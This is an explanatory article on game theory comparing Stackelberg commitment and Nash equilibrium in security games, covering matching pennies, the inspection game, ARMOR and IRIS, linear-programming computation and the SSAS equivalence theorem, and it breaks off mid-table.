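# Value of commitment and the equivalence of Stackelberg and Nash strategies in security games

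## Security games, mixed strategies and the order of moves

A security game is a mathematical model of a conflict between a defender, who has too few guards or checkpoints to protect everything, and an attacker, who looks for a place she has left open. If her schedule were predictable, he would know where to strike, so she leaves part of her choice to chance. In the Stackelberg model, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, she fixes the probabilities in advance and lets the attacker learn them. In the setting of John Nash's equilibrium theory, she chooses them without announcing them. The value of commitment is her payoff from the best policy she can commit to, minus her payoff in Nash equilibrium.

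In a large class of security games, any policy that is best for the defender in the Stackelberg model is also an equilibrium policy in the Nash model, so it is less obvious what the defender gains by committing. The problem arose in work for airport police and air marshals. It applies equally to a developer who randomizes an AI model's defences against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to help with requests it should refuse.

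### Payoffs, mixed strategies and equilibrium

Game theory describes a conflict by listing the players, the actions each can take, and the numerical payoff each receives for every combination of actions. When the outcome depends on chance, a player's expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which chance matters. Two players each put down a coin. If the coins show the same side, player 1 wins one unit from player 2; otherwise, player 2 wins one unit from player 1. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

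| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

One player's gain is always exactly the other's loss, which makes this a zero-sum game.

A best response is an action that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the other. A pure strategy is a single action played for certain, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. In matching pennies, no pair of pure strategies is stable, because the loser would have done better by turning the coin over. Both players therefore need a mixed strategy. Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability p. Her expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. An opponent who knows p will choose the side that gives her the smaller payoff. At p = 0.6, he shows tails every time and she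 loses 0.2 a round on average. She breaks even only at p = 1/2.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. In this game, both players show heads half the time in equilibrium. Neither can gain by changing, since every action then has an expected payoff of zero. When player 2 mixes evenly, player 1 does equally well with any probability of heads, but any probability other than one half would let player 2 exploit her. Not every game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, but Nash showed in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has one in mixed strategies, as Korzhyk (2013) notes in *Security Games*.

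For zero-sum games with two players there is an older and stronger result, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Write u₁ for player 1's payoff, σ for a mixed strategy and s for a single action. The theorem states that

max over σ₁ of [min over s₂ of u₁(σ₁, s₂)] = min over σ₂ of [max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, σ₂)].

On the left, player 1 picks her mixed strategy assuming that player 2 will find the reply that hurts her most. On the right, player 2 picks his mixed strategy first and player 1 finds her best reply. By the theorem, both calculations give the same number, the value of the game, which is zero in matching pennies. In these games, a player therefore neither gains nor loses by letting the opponent learn her probabilities before he moves. Conitzer (2016) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that Stackelberg and Nash strategies coincide in every two-player zero-sum game for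 this reason. The result depends on mixing, because a player who had to show her actual coin first would lose one unit every time.

### The security game

Most real defenders are not in a zero-sum game. A terrorist may value the publicity even if the police catch him, and an attack that matters little to the defender may matter a good deal to him. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) set out the model that *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) adopted and analysed for the general case.

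In the model, the attacker picks one target from a list. The defender assigns each of her resources, such as patrols or officers, to a schedule, which is a set of targets that one resource covers at the same time. A road checkpoint is a schedule with one target, while an air marshal who flies out and back has a schedule with two, one for each flight. The available schedules may differ between resources. A pure strategy for the defender is one complete assignment of resources to schedules, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such assignments.

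Coverage is the probability that a given target is protected under the defender's mixed strategy. If the defender protects targets 1 and 2 on half of all days and targets 2 and 3 on the other half, the coverage of the three targets is 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The defender's strategy affects the payoffs only through these probabilities, because the model assumes that the outcome of an attack depends only on which target was attacked and whether a resource was covering it. A second guard at that target makes no difference, and neither does a guard elsewhere. This assumption is restrictive, but it makes the problem much smaller. Three guards can be placed at three different sites out of ten in 120 ways, but ten coverage probabilities are enough to determine the payoffs.

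Every target i comes with four payoffs. The defender receives Dc(i) if the attacker strikes while the target has cover and Du(i) if it has none; the attacker receives Ac(i) or Au(i). The defining condition of a security game is that Dc(i) is greater than Du(i) and Au(i) is greater than Ac(i) at every target, so that coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. With cᵢ for the coverage of target i and aᵢ for the probability that the attacker strikes it, the expected payoffs are

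defender: Σᵢ aᵢ × [cᵢ × Dc(i) + (1 − cᵢ) × Du(i)]

attacker: Σᵢ aᵢ × [cᵢ × Ac(i) + (1 − cᵢ) × Au(i)].

The defender's two payoffs at a target need not be related to the attacker's two. As a result, a minimax strategy, which makes the attacker's best attainable payoff as low as possible, can differ from the strategy that maximizes the defender's own guaranteed payoff, although the two are the same in a zero-sum game. Suppose the defender has one resource to protect three targets that the attacker finds equally attractive, and values a capture at 1, 2 and 3 respectively and an undefended attack at 0. The minimax strategy covers each target with probability 1/3, while the strategy that maximizes the defender's guaranteed payoff covers them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

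Korzhyk and colleagues also give an example in which the defender has a single resource that can cover any one of three targets:

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | −10 | −11 | 1 | 3 |
| Target 2 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Target 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

Any attack on target 1 is a disaster for the defender, and a guard there barely reduces the damage. Suppose she ignores this and covers each target with probability 1/3. The attacker's expected payoff is then 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3, or about 2.33, at target 1 and about 1.33 at each of the other two. He attacks target 1, and the defender's expected payoff is −10.67. Now suppose she covers target 1 with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.1 each. The attacker's expected payoff is now 1.4 at target 1 and 1.8 at each of the others, so if he knows these probabilities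 he attacks target 2 or 3, and the defender's expected payoff rises to −2.7. Almost all of the improvement comes from diverting the attack to another target rather than from the guard reducing the damage.

### Two orders of moves

That calculation assumed that the attacker knew the coverage before he chose, as he does in the Stackelberg model. The defender chooses a mixed strategy, and the attacker observes it and picks a best response. If several targets are equally good for him, the usual convention is that he attacks the one the defender prefers, which gives a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues argue that the defender can generally make him strictly prefer that target by shifting her probabilities very slightly, so the convention serves mainly to make "the best strategy" well defined.

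In the Nash model, the attacker and defender each choose a strategy without knowing the other's, though not necessarily at the same time. The defender therefore takes the attack as given. She has no reason to guard a target just to deter him from attacking it, so she puts her resource where it does the most good against the attack she expects. In the example, if she expects an attack on target 2, she covers target 2. But then the attacker prefers target 1, so she switches to covering target 1, and he switches to target 2 or 3. No pair of pure strategies is stable, so any equilibrium must be mixed, as in matching pennies.

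The two models also differ in what the players must know. A Stackelberg defender must know the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker needs to know only her policy. A Nash attacker cannot see the defender's policy and has to work it out, so he must know her payoffs too. Korzhyk and colleagues consider this requirement much harder to justify in practice, and suggest that it may be why the people who built working systems chose the Stackelberg model.

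A real defender may not know whether the attacker observes her strategy before he strikes. If he does, she should compute a Stackelberg strategy. If he does not, a Nash strategy seems the right choice, and in general the two strategies can differ.

### ARMOR and IRIS

The dilemma arose in practice with two scheduling programs from the University of Southern California. ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) assigns vehicle checkpoints to the roads into Los Angeles International Airport and bomb-sniffing dogs to its terminals. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, reports that the airport police began a trial with the checkpoints in August 2007 and added the dogs that November. IRIS (Intelligent Randomization In Scheduling) does a similar job for the US Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts undercover officers on commercial flights. Its targets are flights,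 and its schedules are tours that return a marshal to his starting point. *IRIS*, by Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, described the program as still under test, and the service put it into limited use in October 2009.

The police already randomized their checkpoints before they adopted ARMOR, but they did it badly. Officers made the schedules by varying a cycle at random. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) studied these schedules in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* and found that no checkpoint stayed in the same place two days running, so anyone who saw one on Monday could be sure that it would not be there on Tuesday.

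ARMOR works from the same four payoffs per target. The formulas for them came from domain experts and remain confidential. The program also allows for several types of attacker. For example, the police might put a 20 per cent chance on a well-financed group and 80 per cent on an amateur. ARMOR computes the best mixed strategy to commit to, then draws a schedule from it. The number of payoffs became an obstacle for the air marshals, because one week of flights in a test region had 2,571 targets and so 10,284 payoffs. The designers had users rate attributes of flights instead of individual flights, which cut the entries to 114.

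Weighting the probabilities made a large difference in simulation. Under ARMOR's own game models for the dog units, six units spread evenly over the terminals earned the defender −1.47 on average, while three units assigned with the computed weights earned 1.11. The simulated attacker knows the policy and responds optimally, so the results support weighting but cannot show whether real attackers observe the defender's policy before they attack.

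The teams that designed the airport checkpoint and air marshal programs both assumed that attackers observe the defender's strategy before acting. Pita and colleagues reasoned that attackers can watch the police over time and plan accordingly, which is plausible for a checkpoint on a public road but less so for a marshal in plain clothes. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Yin, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2010) examined how Stackelberg and Nash strategies are related, with both programs in view. In the longer journal version a year later, Korzhyk and colleagues argued that an attacker may act without surveillance when watching is costly, the security measures are hard to see and he has no insider to ask. In such cases a model in which both sides move simultaneously may fit better, but the defender who runs the software cannot be sure which model applies.

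### Randomizing, fixing, publishing and revealing

Talk of "announcing a random policy" runs together several things that a defender can do separately.

A defender who randomizes lets chance pick the assignment, but she can change the probabilities every morning and tell nobody. To commit, she must also bind herself to fixed probabilities and give up the freedom to change them. ARMOR did not fully bind the police in this way. Officers could force a checkpoint onto a road or forbid one, and the program only warned them when their changes moved the schedule too far from the computed probabilities. Jain and colleagues report that officers left the schedules alone in practice, but this habit was not a binding commitment.

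Publishing the coverage probabilities may achieve nothing unless the defender also fixes them. Suppose the defender in the three-target example publishes coverage of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the attacker settles on target 2. If nothing binds her, she will want to move her resource there, which would raise her payoff from −2.7 to 0. An attacker who foresees the move will attack target 1 instead, which is then uncovered, and her payoff will be −11. Conitzer makes the general point that if a player merely states what she will do, and would profit from doing something else, the other player has no reason to believe her. Fixing the probabilities without publishing them can still amount to commitment if the attacker can learn them himself, for instance by watching checkpoints for several months.

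Revealing the draw tells the attacker where the resource is today. With the published policy of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and a hidden draw, the defender expects −2.7. If the attacker sees the draw before he chooses, he attacks target 2 or 3 on the days when she is at target 1, and she loses 3. On the other days he attacks target 1, and she loses 11. Her average falls to −4.6. Commitment in the Stackelberg model therefore requires that the attacker know the probabilities but not the outcome. Milind Tambe, one of ARMOR's designers, relied on this distinction when a trade-press reporter raised the possibility of a leak. In *Police behaving predictably*, he compared an outsider who had the software and all its inputs to someone trying to match a roll of 50 dice. Such an outsider could still compute every probability in the policy, and the Stackelberg model already assumes that the attacker knows them.

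## How committing to a mixed strategy can raise a player's payoff

Game theorists call the player who commits the leader and the other player the follower. The leader gives up the freedom to change her mind and lets the follower learn her probabilities. This can still raise her payoff, because the follower now responds to the strategy she has fixed rather than to a guess about what she will want to do. In some games, she gains by committing to a strategy that she would never play in a Nash equilibrium. In others, she plays her equilibrium strategy and gains only because the follower's reply is better for her.

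### Committing to an unattractive action

Conitzer illustrates the advantage of commitment with a game in which each player has two actions. Each cell of the payoff table gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the leader one unit more than Down, whatever the follower does. Without commitment, she therefore plays Up. The follower foresees this and plays Left, so each gets 1. This is the only Nash equilibrium.

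The leader would be better off if she could not play Up. The follower would then expect Down and play Right, and the leader would get 2. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, note that in any two-player game, an extra action may lower a player's payoff in Nash equilibrium but never lowers what she can obtain as leader.

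The leader gets 2 by committing to Down, even though Up remains available. She can do better by committing to a mixed strategy. If she plays Up with probability p, the follower expects p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so he prefers Right whenever p is below 1/2. Her expected payoff against Right is 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so p = 0.49 gives her 2.49. At p = 1/2 the follower is indifferent, and she gets 2.5 if he breaks the tie in her favour. The value of commitment in this game is therefore 1.5, while the follower's expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.5.

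Here too, the follower must not see which action the leader draws. If the follower saw it before responding, the leader would average only 1.5, less than she gets by committing to Down.

The improvement from 2 to 2.5 is an instance of a general result. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that, apart from games with special ties, a leader must be randomizing if her best commitment gives her a higher payoff than every Nash equilibrium. Their proof follows these lines. Suppose that her best commitment were a single action and that the follower had a strictly best reply to it. If another action gave her a higher payoff against that reply, she could play it with a small probability without changing his choice, and she would gain. But her commitment was the best available, so no such action exists, and the two players are in a Nash equilibrium.

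### The same strategy and a better reply

In an inspection game, an inspector decides whether to pay for a check, and an inspectee decides whether to comply with a rule or cheat. Theodore Turocy and Bernhard von Stengel gave an example with the following payoffs, the inspector's first, in their 2001 survey of game theory:

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Do not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
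| Inspect | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

No pair of pure strategies is stable. If the inspector never inspects, the inspectee cheats; if he cheats, she wants to inspect; if she inspects, he complies; and if he complies, she would rather not inspect and save the cost. In the mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities keep the other indifferent. If she inspects with probability p, cheating earns him 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p, which equals the zero he gets from complying when p = 1/10. If he cheats with probability q, her expected payoff is −10q if she doesn't inspect and −(1 − q) − 6q = −1 − 5q if she does. These are equal when q = 1/5, which gives her a payoff of −2.

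If the inspector can commit, she still inspects with probability 1/10. The inspectee is indifferent and, under the usual convention, complies. Each inspection lowers her payoff by 1, so she gets −1/10 on average. To avoid relying on the convention, she can inspect with probability 0.11. Cheating would then lower his expected payoff by 1, so he strictly prefers to comply, and she gets −0.11.

The inspector uses the same strategy in both models, but her payoff is 1.9 higher when she commits first. In Nash equilibrium, the inspectee has to cheat one time in five, because otherwise the inspector would have no reason to inspect. Once she has committed to this strategy, she no longer needs a reason to inspect, so the inspectee can stop cheating. He gets zero either way. In 1966, the game theorist Michael Maschler introduced the idea of an inspector who commits first. In many security games, the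 defender also gains from commitment without changing her strategy.

Leonardos and Melolidakis show that when each player has two actions, the leader's best commitment is also a Nash strategy unless one of her actions is strictly worse than the other against everything the follower can do. This result leaves aside special ties. Down is such an action in Conitzer's game, where the leader's best commitment is to play it with probability one half. The inspector has no such action. The rule does not extend to larger games.

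### Why mixed commitment does not hurt

Committing to a single action can hurt a player badly, as it does in matching pennies if she has to show her coin first. Committing to a mixed strategy avoids this danger, because she can always choose her equilibrium strategy or one very close to it. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves this for every finite two-player game.

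The simplest version concerns nondegenerate games. A game is nondegenerate if no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than the number of actions it uses. Ties are allowed, but only as many as the mixing itself can explain. If someone drew all the payoffs at random from a continuous distribution, the game would be nondegenerate with probability one, which is why theorists also call such games generic. *In a nondegenerate two-player game, the leader's payoff is at least as high as her payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the game without commitment.*

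In the proof, u₁ and u₂ are the leader's and follower's payoffs, and σ and τ are their strategies in an arbitrary Nash equilibrium.

1. The follower's strategy τ uses only actions that are best responses to σ. The leader's equilibrium payoff is an average of u₁(σ, t) over these actions t, so at least one of them gives her the average or more. Call it t*.

2. Because the game is nondegenerate, the leader has some strategy ρ against which t* is the follower's only best response. If she had none, t* would never be better than tied, and a nondegenerate game has no best response of that kind.

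3. Let the leader commit to (1 − ε)σ + ερ for a small positive ε. Compare t* with any other action t of the follower. Against σ, t* is at least as good as t, and against ρ it is strictly better. Against the mixture, t* is therefore strictly better, and the follower chooses it.

4. The leader's payoff is (1 − ε)u₁(σ, t*) + εu₁(ρ, t*). As ε shrinks, this approaches u₁(σ, t*), which is at least her equilibrium payoff. She can thus guarantee herself an amount as close to that payoff as she likes, so a leader who chooses well cannot end up with less.

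Inducing a response is the third step, in which the leader changes her commitment slightly so that the follower strictly prefers the action the leader wants. The inspector did this when she moved from 0.10 to 0.11. It works as long as the follower sees the leader's probabilities accurately enough to notice the difference.

The strict gain comes from the first step of the proof, where the leader replaces an average over the follower's replies with the reply that suits her best. She gains whenever these replies differ in value to her. Leonardos and Melolidakis apply this to equilibria in which both players use all their actions. In a nondegenerate game, commitment strictly improves on such an equilibrium unless the leader's strategy in it already maximizes her guaranteed payoff. The inspector's equilibrium strategy does not maximize hers. Inspecting at a rate of 1/10 earns her −0.1 if the inspectee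 complies and −9.6 if he cheats, while always inspecting would guarantee her −6.

### Ties the leader cannot break

In a degenerate game the leader may be unable to induce the reply she wants. Here is a small example:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 0, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the leader commits to Up, the follower is indifferent between Left and Right, and she may get anything from 0 to 5 depending on how he breaks the tie. She wants him to play Right, but if she shifts any probability to Down, he strictly prefers Left. Right is therefore never his only best response, so the second step of the proof fails.

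Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, show that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs always form an interval, which is a single number in nondegenerate games. The lowest payoff in this interval is at least as high as her lowest Nash payoff, and the highest is at least as high as her highest Nash payoff. In the example, both the interval and the range of Nash payoffs run from 0 to 5. A leader who meets an unhelpful follower can therefore do worse than the same player in a favourable Nash equilibrium, so "commitment never hurts" is true only when one compares the lowest payoffs with each other or the highest with each other. Leonardos and Melolidakis treat the lowest payoff in the interval as the proper measure of the value of commitment, because the leader can secure it against any follower who maximizes his own payoff.

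### Computing the best commitment

A leader with many actions cannot find her best mixture by inspection. Testing a grid of probabilities is also impractical, because with ten actions and steps of one percentage point there are more than four trillion mixtures. In 2006, Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published an exact method that avoids this search. It uses linear programming, which maximizes a linear function subject to linear constraints and has fast algorithms.

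The method considers the follower's actions one at a time. For each action t, it finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those to which t is a best response. With p(s) for the probability of the leader's action s, the program is

maximize Σₛ p(s) × u₁(s, t)

subject to Σₛ p(s) × [u₂(s, t) − u₂(s, t′)] ≥ 0 for every follower action t′,

with the probabilities non-negative and summing to one. The constraints ensure that the follower does not prefer some other action t′. If no mixture satisfies them, t is never a best response and drops out. The leader solves one program per follower action and keeps the solution with the highest payoff.

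Solving Conitzer's two-by-two game takes two linear programs, one for each of the follower's actions. Left is a best response if the leader plays Up with probability p of at least 1/2. Her payoff is then p, so she sets p = 1 and gets 1. Right is a best response if p is at most 1/2. Her payoff is then 2 + p, so she sets p = 1/2 and gets 2.5. The second payoff is higher, so she commits to playing Up with probability 1/2.

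No comparably fast method is known for finding Nash equilibria. Finding even one equilibrium of a two-player game is complete for the complexity class PPAD, which computer scientists generally take as a reason to stop looking for an efficient algorithm. Commitment makes the computation easier because the follower responds to a known strategy, so there is no need to find two strategies that are best responses to each other.

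### Correlated equilibrium and several followers

A leader also does at least as well as she could with a trusted mediator. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a distribution that both players know and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying. Every Nash equilibrium corresponds to a correlated equilibrium in which the two actions are drawn independently, but some correlated equilibria give higher payoffs than any Nash equilibrium.

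The comparison follows from another linear program, due to Conitzer and Korzhyk. The program for the leader's best correlated equilibrium has a set of constraints for each player, which give that player an incentive to follow the recommended action. A leader who can commit needs no such incentive, so her constraints can be removed, and removing them cannot lower the maximum. In the resulting program, she draws both actions, recommends one to the follower and plays the other herself. Her payoff is no higher than under ordinary mixed commitment. When she recommends an action t, her own play conditional on that recommendation is a mixed strategy to which t is a best response. Her overall payoff is an average over the recommendations, so she does at least as well by committing to the best of these mixed strategies and recommending nothing.

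Von Stengel and Zamir find that most of their two-player conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. After the leader commits, the followers still face a game among themselves, and she cannot choose the outcome she prefers. Suppose that she shows heads or tails while two followers each call a side, and that she pays them one unit to share if both call the side she shows. Without commitment, the followers cannot agree on heads, because she would then show tails. They have to randomize separately, and whatever probabilities they use, she can keep her average loss to 1/4 or less by showing the right side. If she commits, her safest choice is to show each side half the time. But the followers know that she can no longer react, so they can both call heads and win half the time, which doubles her expected loss from 1/4 to 1/2. A defender who faces several independent attackers therefore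 cannot rely on the two-player theorem.

### Zero-sum games and their relatives

In a two-player zero-sum game, the minimax theorem rules out any gain from commitment. The follower's best replies all give the leader the same payoff, so she gains nothing by inducing one rather than another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used this order of moves when they introduced the value of a zero-sum game, imagining that one player chooses a mixed strategy first and the other replies knowing the probabilities but not the result of the draw.

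Leonardos and Melolidakis asked how far a game can depart from zero-sum before commitment becomes valuable. Commitment still has no value in weakly unilaterally competitive games. The payoffs in these games need not sum to zero, but a player who raises her own payoff by changing her strategy never raises her opponent's, and a change that leaves her own payoff the same also leaves his the same.

The Traveler's Dilemma shows how much a player can gain by committing to a mixed strategy. Two travellers each claim a whole number from 2 to 100, and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the lower claimant also gets a bonus of 2 and the higher claimant pays a penalty of 2. Each wants to undercut the other by one, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2. The game belongs to a class that Robert Aumann proposed as a generalization of zero-sum games, and the equilibrium payoff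 of 2 is also the most that either player can guarantee. Yet if a leader commits to claiming 100, 99 and 97 with probability one third each, 99 is a best response, and both players then expect about 98.3. The commitment benefits the follower as much as the leader because it stops the undercutting that hurts them both. Leonardos and Melolidakis point out that this outcome is also much closer to what people do in experiments.

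### How large the gain can be

In *On the value of commitment*, Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer (2014) measure the benefit of commitment with ratios rather than differences. The value of pure commitment is the leader's payoff from committing to her best single action divided by her payoff without commitment. The value of mixed commitment is the same ratio with her best mixed strategy in place of the single action. A third ratio divides the mixed commitment payoff by the pure commitment payoff. For Conitzer's game, the three ratios are 2, 2.5 and 1.25.

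None of the three has an upper limit, even in games with two actions on each side. Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, proves this with small changes to Conitzer's game:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | ε, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 1 − ε, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Up, the follower plays Left, and she gets ε. If she commits to Down, he plays Right and she gets 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, commitment raises her payoff from 0.01 to 0.99, a factor of 99, and this factor grows without limit as ε approaches zero. To show the advantage of mixing, Letchford replaces the payoff of 1 − ε with 2ε. Committing to Down then earns her only 0.02, while committing to play each action about half the time earns her about 0.51.

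Similar examples exist for symmetric games with three actions, for games in which the players move in turn, and even for security games with two targets, where commitment barely changes the defender's strategy.

These ratios depend on where the payoff scale has its zero. Adding 10 to every payoff in Conitzer's game doesn't change how anyone should play, but it cuts the value of mixed commitment from 2.5 to about 1.14. In the example with ε, the leader always gains less than 1 in absolute terms, and the ratio becomes very large only because she starts with a payoff close to zero. Ratios also make little sense when payoffs are negative, as the inspector's are, and Letchford assumes that no payoffs are negative.

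Costs have a more natural zero than payoffs, and Letchford finds a class of games in which there is a firm limit on how much commitment can reduce a player's cost. Suppose that n drivers choose routes through a network in which the cost of each road rises in proportion to the number of drivers on it. A driver alone on the network would take the lowest-cost route, at some cost c, and no commitment can bring her cost below c. Without commitment she can still take that route, and her cost is at most nc even if all the other drivers use every road on it. Commitment can therefore reduce her cost by a factor of at most n, and Letchford constructs networks in which it reduces her cost by that full factor.

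Worst cases do not tell a player how often commitment is worth having. Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer therefore also studied averages over randomly drawn games. For games with two actions on each side, a direct calculation gives the frequency of a gain. Let all eight payoffs be independent draws from a uniform distribution, and compare the leader's best mixed commitment with her best Nash equilibrium:

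| Type of game | Share of all games | How often the leader gains |
|---|---|---|
| The follower has one action that is always better | 1/2 | never |
| Both players want to coordinate | 1/8 | never |
| Each player's best action depends on the other's, and they chase each other as in matching pennies | 1/8 | always |
| The leader has one action that is always better, but the follower does not | 1/4 | about 30 per cent |

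Commitment gives the leader a higher payoff than every Nash equilibrium in about one game in five. More than half of these games are of the third type, in which the leader keeps her equilibrium strategy and the follower's reply is better for her. The inspection game is an example. The rest resemble Conitzer's game. Commitment can still help in coordination games, because it lets the leader choose which equilibrium the players reach.

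In *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, Kamenica and Lin (2024) study a different setting, in which a sender provides information to a receiver who then acts. In their running example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant who is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the prosecutor cannot commit to how he will report, the judge ignores him and always acquits. If he can commit to a test that flags every guilty defendant and each innocent one with probability 3/7, a flagged defendant is guilty with probability one half, and the judge convicts 60 per cent of the time. A test that never randomized would secure convictions only 30 per cent of the time.

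Kamenica and Lin prove that, except in a negligible set of cases, commitment has value for the sender exactly when his best policy under commitment requires him to randomize. They also show that if both parties' preferences are drawn at random and the receiver has n possible actions, commitment has no value with probability at least 1/nⁿ. With two actions, this bound is 1/4, and the probability approaches 1/4 as the number of possible states of the world grows.

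## Why the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy

In the inspection game, the inspector inspects at the same rate whether or not she can commit. The same holds for the defender in security games, whatever the payoffs, under a mild condition on her schedules. *If a resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover any of its subsets, every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy.* Yin, Korzhyk and colleagues published this theorem in 2010. Korzhyk and colleagues call the condition the SSAS property, for "subsets of schedules are schedules".

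In every security game, the defender's Nash strategies are the same as her minimax strategies, which make the attacker's best attainable payoff as low as possible. If the game also has the SSAS property, all her Stackelberg strategies are minimax strategies, and therefore Nash strategies. This result concerns the defender's probabilities. Her payoff can still be higher when she commits, because the attacker may respond differently.

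### The policy in the three-target example

The defender again has a single resource and three targets. Without a guard, target 1 is worth 3 to the attacker and the other two are worth 2 each. A guard at any target lowers the attacker's payoff there by 2.

We can find the defender's minimax strategy by starting with no coverage, where the attacker's best choice is target 1, with a payoff of 3. Covering target 1 half the time lowers his expected payoff there to 2, the same as at the other two targets. The defender then has a probability of 1/2 left to assign, and she has to lower all three payoffs together, because he would attack any target where his payoff stayed higher. An equal split adds 1/6 to each target, so the coverage is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) and the attacker expects 5/3 everywhere. Any other allocation would cover at least one target less, and he would get more than 5/3 by attacking it.

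This policy is also the defender's Stackelberg strategy. She badly wants to avoid an attack on target 1, so its coverage must be at least 1/2 higher than that of the target she wants the attacker to choose. Targets 2 and 3 need equal coverage x, because he would otherwise choose the one with less. Total coverage is then at least 3x + 1/2 and cannot exceed 1, so x is at most 1/6. With x = 1/6 and an attack on target 2 or 3, she expects −2.5, slightly better than the −2.7 she gets from coverage of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

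For the defender's policy to be a Nash strategy as well, there must be some mix of attacks against which she cannot gain by changing it. Guarding the attacked target improves her payoff by 1 if it is target 1 and by 3 if it is target 2 or 3. Suppose the attacker strikes targets 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Guarding target 1 then raises her expected payoff by 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and guarding target 2 or 3 raises it by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. She cannot gain by moving the resource, and the attacker cannot gain by choosing differently, because every target gives him an expected payoff of 5/3.

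The defender guards target 1 two thirds of the time because most of the attacks come there, even though a guard does little good at that target and she has no hope of deterring anyone. The attacker has to strike target 1 three times as often as either of the others, or she would move the guard away.

### A zero-sum game with the same coverage

The general proof begins with what each player has at stake in a guard's presence. Write

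ΔD(i) = Dc(i) − Du(i) and ΔA(i) = Au(i) − Ac(i)

for the amount that coverage of target i adds to the defender's payoff and takes from the attacker's when he strikes there. Both are positive by the definition of a security game.

In the Nash model, the defender takes the attack probabilities aᵢ as given. If she changes her coverage from c′ to c, her expected payoff changes by

Σᵢ aᵢ × (cᵢ − c′ᵢ) × ΔD(i).

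Everything else in the defender's payoff cancels out, including the damage from an attack on an unguarded target. That damage matters a great deal to her, but in this model she cannot influence which target the attacker chooses.

Now construct a second game with the same targets, resources, schedules and attacker payoffs, but replace the defender's payoffs at each target with −Ac(i) and −Au(i). This second game is zero-sum. If the attacker strikes with probabilities bᵢ, the same change in coverage is worth

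Σᵢ bᵢ × (cᵢ − c′ᵢ) × ΔA(i)

to the defender. Choose these probabilities by rescaling the original ones:

bᵢ = λ × aᵢ × ΔD(i) / ΔA(i),

where λ is the positive number that makes them add up to one. Then bᵢ × ΔA(i) equals λ × aᵢ × ΔD(i) at every target, so the second sum is λ times the first. The two sums always have the same sign. The defender therefore prefers c to c′ against the attack a in the original game exactly when she prefers c to c′ against b in the zero-sum game, and her best responses are the same.

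The attacker's best responses also carry over. His payoffs are the same in both games, and a mixed strategy is a best response whenever every target it might strike gives him his highest payoff. Rescaling can change how likely he is to attack each target, but not which targets he might attack. Hence *(c, a) is a Nash equilibrium of the original game if and only if (c, b) is a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game*. Dividing by the same ratios turns b back into a, so each equilibrium of one game corresponds to exactly one equilibrium of the other.

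In the three-target example, ΔA is 2 for every target and ΔD is 1, 3 and 3, so the ratios ΔD/ΔA are 1/2, 3/2 and 3/2. Multiplying the attack probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 by these ratios gives 0.3 each, or 1/3 each after normalization. The attacker therefore attacks each target with equal probability in the zero-sum game, while the defender's coverage is still (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

### Why security games are not zero-sum in disguise

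The theorem would add little to von Neumann's if security games were only zero-sum games in different units. Games of that sort are called strategically zero-sum. Moulin and Vial introduced them in 1978 and showed that a game belongs to this class if one can multiply each player's payoffs by a positive constant so that, in each cell of the payoff table, the two players' payoffs add up to one number for the row plus one for the column.

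Korzhyk and colleagues show that security games need not pass this test. Their example is the game in which the attacker finds three targets equally attractive, while the defender values a capture at 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Let rows stand for the target she covers and columns for the target he attacks. Multiply her payoffs by u and his by v, and add them:

| | Attack on 1 | Attack on 2 | Attack on 3 |
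|---|---|---|---|
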